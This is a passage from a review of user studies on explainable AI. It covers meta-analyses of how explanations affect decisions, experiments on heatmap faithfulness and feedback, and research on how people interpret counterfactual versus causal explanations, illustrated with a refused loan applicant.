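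Comparing an explanation with a placebo is another way to test whether its content matters. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) did this in a large experiment and found that feature attributions helped people make decisions only marginally, and that in some cases people decided worse with them. Researchers who worked with fraud analysts reported on AIhub in 2023 that LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter did not improve the analysts' decisions compared with the baseline.

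### Haag's meta-analysis of decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people chose between options, and their choices could be scored as correct or incorrect. Some people had no help, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw a prediction with an explanation. The explanations were feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples of similar cases.

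To combine results from different tasks, Haag measured each difference between groups in standard deviations. If people's accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 would be a difference of 7.5 points.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with explanation, against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
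| Prediction with explanation, against prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

With a standard deviation of 15 points, the first effect would be about 8 points and the second a little over 1. The first comparison gave people a prediction as well as an explanation, so only the second effect measures what the explanation adds. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the model's prediction.

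Results varied greatly between studies, especially in the comparison with no support. Without the most extreme results, the first effect fell to 0.40 and the second barely changed, at 0.10, so a few unusual results do not explain either average. Haag also found no sign that researchers had selectively published favourable results.

Study quality matters more for the second effect. Haag checked each study for problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting, and rated 17 as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns, and 4 as having a high risk. The average benefit of adding an explanation was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which could be due to chance. It was 0.11 in the middle group and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so explanations may add nothing to the average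 decision.

The effect compared with no support did not follow this pattern. It was 0.62 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.37 in those with some concerns, a difference that could be due to chance. Weak methods may therefore have made explanations seem more useful than they are, but there is no similar reason to doubt that people benefit from the predictions.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Compared with a prediction alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The interval for counterfactuals, −0.26 to 0.21, includes the estimates for the other two types, so the data are too imprecise to rank the three types or to show that they work equally well. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type. For example, an explanation that makes people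 imagine alternatives may help them explore a problem but be of little use in a quick classification.

### Why better decisions are not the same as understanding

These results are about decisions, and Haag excluded studies that asked people to predict a model's output. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation from an accurate model may make much better decisions without understanding the model at all. Another officer may know the model's formula and predict every output, but this doesn't tell him who will repay. If the model judges repayment better than he does, overruling it may make his decisions worse.

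In the apartment experiments, people who read the two-feature formula understood the model better, in the sense that they could predict it better, but they did not use its advice better. A small effect on decisions is therefore weak evidence that explanations fail to produce understanding, but much stronger evidence against companies' hope that adding explanations to a system will improve decisions.

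Understanding can also matter when it doesn't improve any decision. Our applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, and a study of how accurately loan officers predict repayment doesn't measure whether she found out.

### Does a more faithful explanation teach people more?

Machine-learning researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful and assume that a more faithful one will help people more. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this assumption with 200 people on a task where common sense didn't help. Participants saw a jagged line and predicted whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. A peak in one stretch of the line meant A, and a valley meant B. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the stretch that determined the class.

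The researchers wrote the rule themselves instead of using a real AI, which let them control exactly how accurate the heatmaps were. For some participants, the highlighted area covered the right stretch completely, apart from a little noise. For others, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

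| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so people learned almost nothing from the two least accurate kinds of heatmap. People's accuracy clearly fell when overlap dropped from 100% to 70%, but the further drop to 55% made little difference. The study was too small to settle whether 85% overlap is worse than 100%. A developer who raised a method's faithfulness from 55% to 70% might report a real improvement that no user would notice.

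Even fully accurate heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others stayed close to chance. Participants still had to work out what to look for in the highlighted areas. Some seem never to have done so. When asked about the AI's rule, they described only the highlighted areas and not the line underneath.

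Of the 23 people who predicted well, 12 named the rule correctly, 9 named a wrong one, and 2 reported no pattern. People can therefore predict well without being able to explain the rule, as Speith and colleagues' account allows. Some may have learned to recognise a shape without being able to describe it, since an unfamiliar pattern is hard to put into words. An experiment that used only one of the two tests would have given a different count of how many people understood.

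Participants' reports of their own understanding were less sensitive to the heatmaps' accuracy. With full overlap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their predictions were barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy when the heatmaps were fully accurate, and mostly not at all otherwise. Users may therefore be unable to tell when an unfaithful explanation has taught them nothing. Baer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people also thought they understood more than they could demonstrate.

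Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment doesn't show whether the inaccurate ones did harm or merely failed to help. Real explanations may also go wrong in ways other than pointing slightly to one side. But the experiment separates two requirements that evaluations often merge: an explanation has to be accurate enough, and people have to know what to do with it.

### Do the experiments give people a chance to learn?

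People usually learn by finding out whether they were right, but few experiments tell participants this. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the lack of feedback makes the results look worse than they need to. They re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Berger and colleagues define synergy as the combination doing better than either alone.

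The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions. Participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74 studies. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

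This pattern may arise because an explanation can give people a reason to trust a model, and without feedback they can't find out when that trust is misplaced. With feedback, a loan officer might notice that the model tends to be wrong when its explanation relies heavily on the balance, and start checking those cases herself.

The evidence that feedback makes a difference is still thin. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and only 24 of the 370 results come from that combination. None of the 74 studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or better models. Berger and colleagues checked whether the factors Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded could explain the difference and found that they didn't change the pattern, but they describe their analysis as "by no means definitive".

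The argument does reveal a gap in Haag's meta-analysis, which left out studies where people saw explanations only after finishing a task. Some of those studies were about learning for the next task, so explanations may have benefits that Haag's average doesn't measure. But participants in two of the experiments above did get feedback, and it was not enough. In the first apartment experiment, people learned the true price of each of the ten practice apartments, and those who could read the formula still overlooked the model's mistakes on the last two. They may have learned little from ordinary apartments about unusual ones. Baer and colleagues gave feedback after every practice prediction, yet more than half of the people with fully accurate heatmaps stayed below 80%. With less accurate heatmaps, average accuracy during practice never clearly rose above chance.

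Twenty practice cases may be too few, and people might do better after a month of using a system at work. Even then, they may not learn how the model works. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned over time to agree with an AI that outperformed them, provided they had informative signals. A loan officer can likewise learn that a model does badly with self-employed applicants without knowing why.

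The feedback people get also depends on their position. The loan officer sees many applications but may wait years to find out who repaid. The applicant sees one decision, about herself. But if she wants to understand the model rather than predict repayment, the only feedback she needs is the model's output, which the bank could give her in seconds for as many invented applications as she likes.

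## How people understand counterfactual explanations

The bank can tell our applicant, "We refused the loan because you had only 25,000 in the bank", or "We would have granted the loan if you had had 30,000". Both sentences point to her balance, but Ruth Byrne, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, argues that people mentally represent such sentences differently and draw different conclusions from them.

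### One possibility or two

Celar and Byrne (2023) summarise an account of how people understand causal and counterfactual explanations in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. When people hear a sentence with "because", they first think only of the facts, such as that an applicant had a balance of 25,000 and was refused a loan. They know that things could have been otherwise but don't think about it straight away. A counterfactual makes them think of two possibilities from the start, the facts and the alternative in which she has 30,000 and gets the loan. In eye-tracking experiments, people who heard a counterfactual looked at pictures of both possibilities, while people who heard a causal statement looked only at the picture of the facts.

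Counterfactuals make some conclusions easier to reach because they lead people to think of two possibilities. Suppose someone hears the rule "if her balance is 30,000, the bank grants the loan" and then learns that the bank refused. It follows that her balance was not 30,000, but many people find this step hard because the rule makes them think only of a granted loan. The counterfactual "if her balance had been 30,000, the bank would have granted the loan" makes them think of the refusal too. Thinking of both possibilities also takes more mental effort, and people spontaneously come up with fewer counterfactual explanations than causal ones.

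Causal and counterfactual explanations can direct attention to different things. When a drunk driver crashes into someone, people tend to name the driver as the cause, but when they imagine how the crash might not have happened, they tend to imagine the victim driving home a different way. A counterfactual can therefore focus on something that hardly anyone would call the cause. Yet counterfactuals also strengthen causal beliefs. People who read "I would have got high marks if I had had extra time" become more likely to think that the lack of time caused the low marks.

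In *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Byrne (2019) warned that some counterfactuals help people understand a system more than others. Her account gives reason to expect people to learn more from counterfactual explanations than from causal ones, as long as the extra effort they require doesn't cancel the benefit.

### Predicting a drink-driving app

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports an experiment with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach.

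Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another saw the answer with a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A third saw only the answer. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

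| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Answer only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Across both halves of the experiment, the counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group without explanations, but not significantly better than the causal group. It was more satisfied and more trusting than the causal group, but not significantly more so than the group without explanations, so the ratings may reflect a dislike of the causal explanations more than a liking for counterfactuals. Being told that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units adds little for someone who can already see both facts.

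The counterfactual also included the fact that John would have been under the limit with 3 units. This gave the counterfactual group a second example of the app's behaviour each time, but they still did only about two percentage points better than the causal group. The small advantage may still be real. The doctoral thesis *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024) reports two further experiments, with 136 and 211 people, and concludes that counterfactuals improve slightly on causal explanations and that people prefer them.

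The type of feature also mattered. Between the first and second halves, people got better at judging cases by gender and stomach fullness, which have two values each, but not by units, weight or time. They improved whichever explanation they saw, so the improvement probably came from practice. Salary and balance, like units, weight and time, are features of the harder kind.

### Deciding for oneself

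Celar and Byrne removed the extra fact by using vaguer explanations. The counterfactual explanation was that Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol", and the causal one was that she was under it "because she drank few units of alcohol". They also gave some participants a fictional chemical safety app that used the same cases with new labels. For instance, units of alcohol became pH, and stomach fullness became a technical rating.

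In the first experiment, 177 people saw 16 cases with explanations and then predicted the app's answers for 16 new ones. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted equally well with either. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. The alcohol and chemical cases had the same underlying structure, so most of what people knew about the alcohol app probably came from what they already knew about alcohol.

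In the second experiment, 173 other people imagined that each new case was about themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Celar and Byrne counted a decision as accurate if it agreed with the app. This time people who had seen counterfactuals were more accurate overall, perhaps because people normally use counterfactuals to think about their own goals.

But the advantage appeared only in cases that the app classified as safe. In unsafe cases, people who had seen causal explanations did better. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations are most effective when they mention the bad outcome, such as being "over the limit". That phrase appears in the counterfactual for someone who can drive and in the causal explanation for someone who can't.

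A shift in people's willingness to take risks could also explain the result. All participants had seen explanations of both safe and unsafe cases, and none saw explanations while deciding. By the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals, the counterfactual group agreed with the app about 15 percentage points more often in safe cases and 8 points less often in unsafe ones. There were only two possible answers, so this group must have chosen to drive or handle the chemical more often in both. The counterfactuals may have made people more willing to take risks as well as better informed. Byrne's *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* likewise says that counterfactual explanations can influence choices between safe and risky options.

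This matters for our applicant because her counterfactual describes a better outcome than the one she got. Other research suggests that comparisons with a better outcome help people plan, as when a student thinks "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" and decides to study. But in Celar and Byrne's second experiment, counterfactuals had the advantage for people with good outcomes, where the comparison is with something worse. If that difference was partly due to boldness, we can't tell from the experiment which kind of comparison teaches people more.

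Two final experiments, with 370 people in total, reversed all the app's answers and explanations. People no longer preferred counterfactuals. They agreed with the alcohol app's answers only 42% or 43% of the time because they relied on their own knowledge, and they rated its explanations as less helpful than the chemical app's. Their agreement with the chemical app was close to chance. An explanation may therefore help people notice a bad model when they know the subject, but the applicant may know too little about lending to do so.

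### Learning to feed aliens

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) introduced a game in which players look after a pack of aliens, so prior knowledge doesn't help them. They choose how much of each of five plants to feed the pack, which then grows or shrinks. After every two feedings, they see their choices alongside counterfactual ones that would have given better results. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) report in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* that a separate study with this game showed that such explanations helped players more than having none.

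Kuhl and colleagues then compared two kinds of counterfactual in a study of 100 players. One group saw the closest choice that would have given a better result. The other saw a plausible choice, which had to be one of the examples in the model's training data. In the game, growth depended on the amount of plant 2, but only if the player also used one or two of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. The other two plants had no effect.

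The researchers expected players to learn more from the plausible counterfactuals, because these would show what the data looked like, but they learned more from the closest ones. In a survey afterwards, the two groups reported no difference in their experience of the explanations, so a company that relied on the survey would have missed the difference in learning.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find a counterfactual plausible when it resembles what actually happened, so the closest ones may have seemed more plausible to players than the examples from the data. Players may also find it easier to identify a cause from a small change. If choosing two of plant 4 instead of three would have helped, the player knows that plant 4 matters, but if the better choice differs in four plants, she can't tell which of them mattered.

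The same is true of the two loan counterfactuals. "A balance of 30,000" shows that the balance matters, but "a salary of 85,000 and a balance of 28,000" leaves open whether both changes were necessary. As noted earlier, the second is safer advice in case the bank changes its model, so the counterfactual that teaches the most may not be the best one to follow. The game also can't show how people react to implausible counterfactuals about a familiar subject, because players didn't know which combinations of plants were normal.

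### Office plants and salaries

In the alien game, the model determined what happened to the aliens. Most models only predict outcomes that have other causes, and people can then draw the wrong conclusion about those causes from a true counterfactual. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, might well raise pay. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from high pay, and owning an office plant seems irrelevant.

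The control group considered these factors without any mention of AI. A second group learned that an AI system used the factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor. One was that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

Participants answered questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. One question, about association, was whether they would expect people with the factor to earn more. Another, about intervention, was whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the factor to try to raise his salary, assuming he had the resources. Participants also rated their confidence in their expectations.

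People who saw counterfactuals gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. But their expectations of how well the factors would predict salary were not significantly higher than those of people who had seen only the system's prediction. The counterfactuals seem to have changed what people thought would happen if Tom acted, without changing their view of which factors go with high pay. Recommendations rose for most factors, but not significantly for an advanced degree or the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already recommended strongly.

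Participants confused causes of the output with causes in the world. If a real system responded to office plants, entering one in Tom's record would change its prediction, so the plant would be a cause of the output, but Tom's employer would still pay him the same. Wang and colleagues found that researchers made this mistake with feature attributions. Here, members of the public made it after reading a single sentence about each factor.

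The loan explanation is easier to interpret correctly because the bank's model decides who gets a loan, and a higher balance would change the outcome. But this doesn't mean that borrowing money from her brother to raise her balance would help the applicant repay the loan.

In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn tried to correct the mistake. They divided 271 people into the same three groups and gave half of each group a note. For people who saw explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that factors correlated with higher salaries don't necessarily cause them, and that the explanations were about those correlations. The note appeared on its own page, and people saw a reminder before the questions.

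People who saw counterfactuals again gave the strongest recommendations when there was no note, but with the note their recommendations fell to about the level of people who had seen only a prediction. The note did not significantly change anyone's expectations about which factors go with high pay, so it probably didn't work by making people distrust the system in general.

The correction may have been incomplete, though. In this experiment, people who had seen only a prediction also gave stronger recommendations than the control group, so matching their level doesn't necessarily mean the whole error was removed. Participants may also have guessed from the reminders which answers the researchers wanted. A line of small print in a bank's letter might have less effect.

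The note was also imprecise, because a counterfactual does give a cause of the system's output. It would be more accurate to warn Tom that a change could alter the system's prediction without altering his salary.

### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual usually gives one value, and readers have to guess whether nearby values would work too. The bank could instead tell our applicant that any salary from 75,000 to 80,000 with any balance from 30,000 to 35,000 would have been enough. Even the lowest pair scores zero, so the bank would accept every combination.

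In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a range of values with single-value counterfactuals, feature attributions and no explanation. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with help from a model trained on synthetic data about Dutch homes. Each counterfactual described changes to a house that would have lowered its predicted price by 50,000.

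In the first part, people saw 20 houses with the model's predictions and any explanations their group received, and estimated the true prices. Only the interval group had significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. Its errors were about 0.16 lower on a standardised scale, compared with 0.12 for single values and 0.10 for attributions. The three explanation groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the data don't show that intervals are better than single values, although Röber and colleagues call intervals clearly superior.

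The second part tested understanding of the model more directly. People saw 20 more houses without the model's predictions and estimated both the true price and what the model would predict. None of the explanations significantly improved either estimate, so the benefit in the first part seems to have depended on seeing the model's prediction.

In the last part, people chose for each of 30 houses whether to let the model estimate the price or estimate it themselves. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations when all ten features of the house were visible, but not when three were hidden. People generally made larger errors when they made their own estimates, so trusting this model was often sensible. The experiment didn't vary the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether intervals would also make people trust an inaccurate one.

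### Computed metrics and users' ratings

Developers usually evaluate counterfactuals with computed metrics, such as the number of features changed. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven such metrics match people's ratings. They generated counterfactuals for models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated people's obesity levels and predicted heart disease. They selected 85 of these counterfactuals, and 167 people each rated 12 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction.

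Across all 85 counterfactuals, the trust score was the only metric that correlated significantly with the combined rating. It measures how much closer the altered case is to known cases of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation was 0.31, and all the others were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results also varied by topic. For mushrooms, several metrics, including the number and size of the changes, correlated negatively with ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. But 1 was the best rating on their four-point scale, and they don't mention reversing the scale before the analysis, so the direction of these preferences is uncertain.

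Combining metrics did not solve the problem. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average each kind predicted ratings worse than guessing the mean. The best combination accounted for a third of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the example they describe in most detail. Using more than three or four metrics made predictions worse.

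With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. Individual raters also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any metric could match their ratings. The results are still good evidence against using these metrics instead of asking people.

A mismatch between a metric and users' ratings is weak evidence that the metric fails to measure usefulness. In one study, which used a game about aliens, players learned more from closer counterfactuals but didn't rate them differently. A developer who chose metrics by how well they matched users' ratings might therefore reject one that predicts learning.

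### From understanding to action

Supporters of counterfactual explanations often say that people can act on them, but researchers seldom check whether they can. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% of the papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested specific properties of the proposed method.

Few of the experiments above measured how people acted, and most of those that did used imagined choices. The alien game came closest to measuring real action, because players made new choices after each explanation and saw the results. Participants in Celar and Byrne's experiments only imagined driving or handling chemicals, and those in Tešić and Hahn's advised a fictional friend. None of these studies followed people who had received an unfavourable decision to see whether they chose a practical response, carried it out and got a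 better result.

Counterfactuals led to better choices in the alien game, where a change that improved the model's output also made the pack grow, but to worse advice for Tom, whose salary did not depend on the model's output. A useful experiment would let people in our applicant's position choose between saving, seeking a raise and borrowing from a relative, and record how many could repay as well as how many got the loan.
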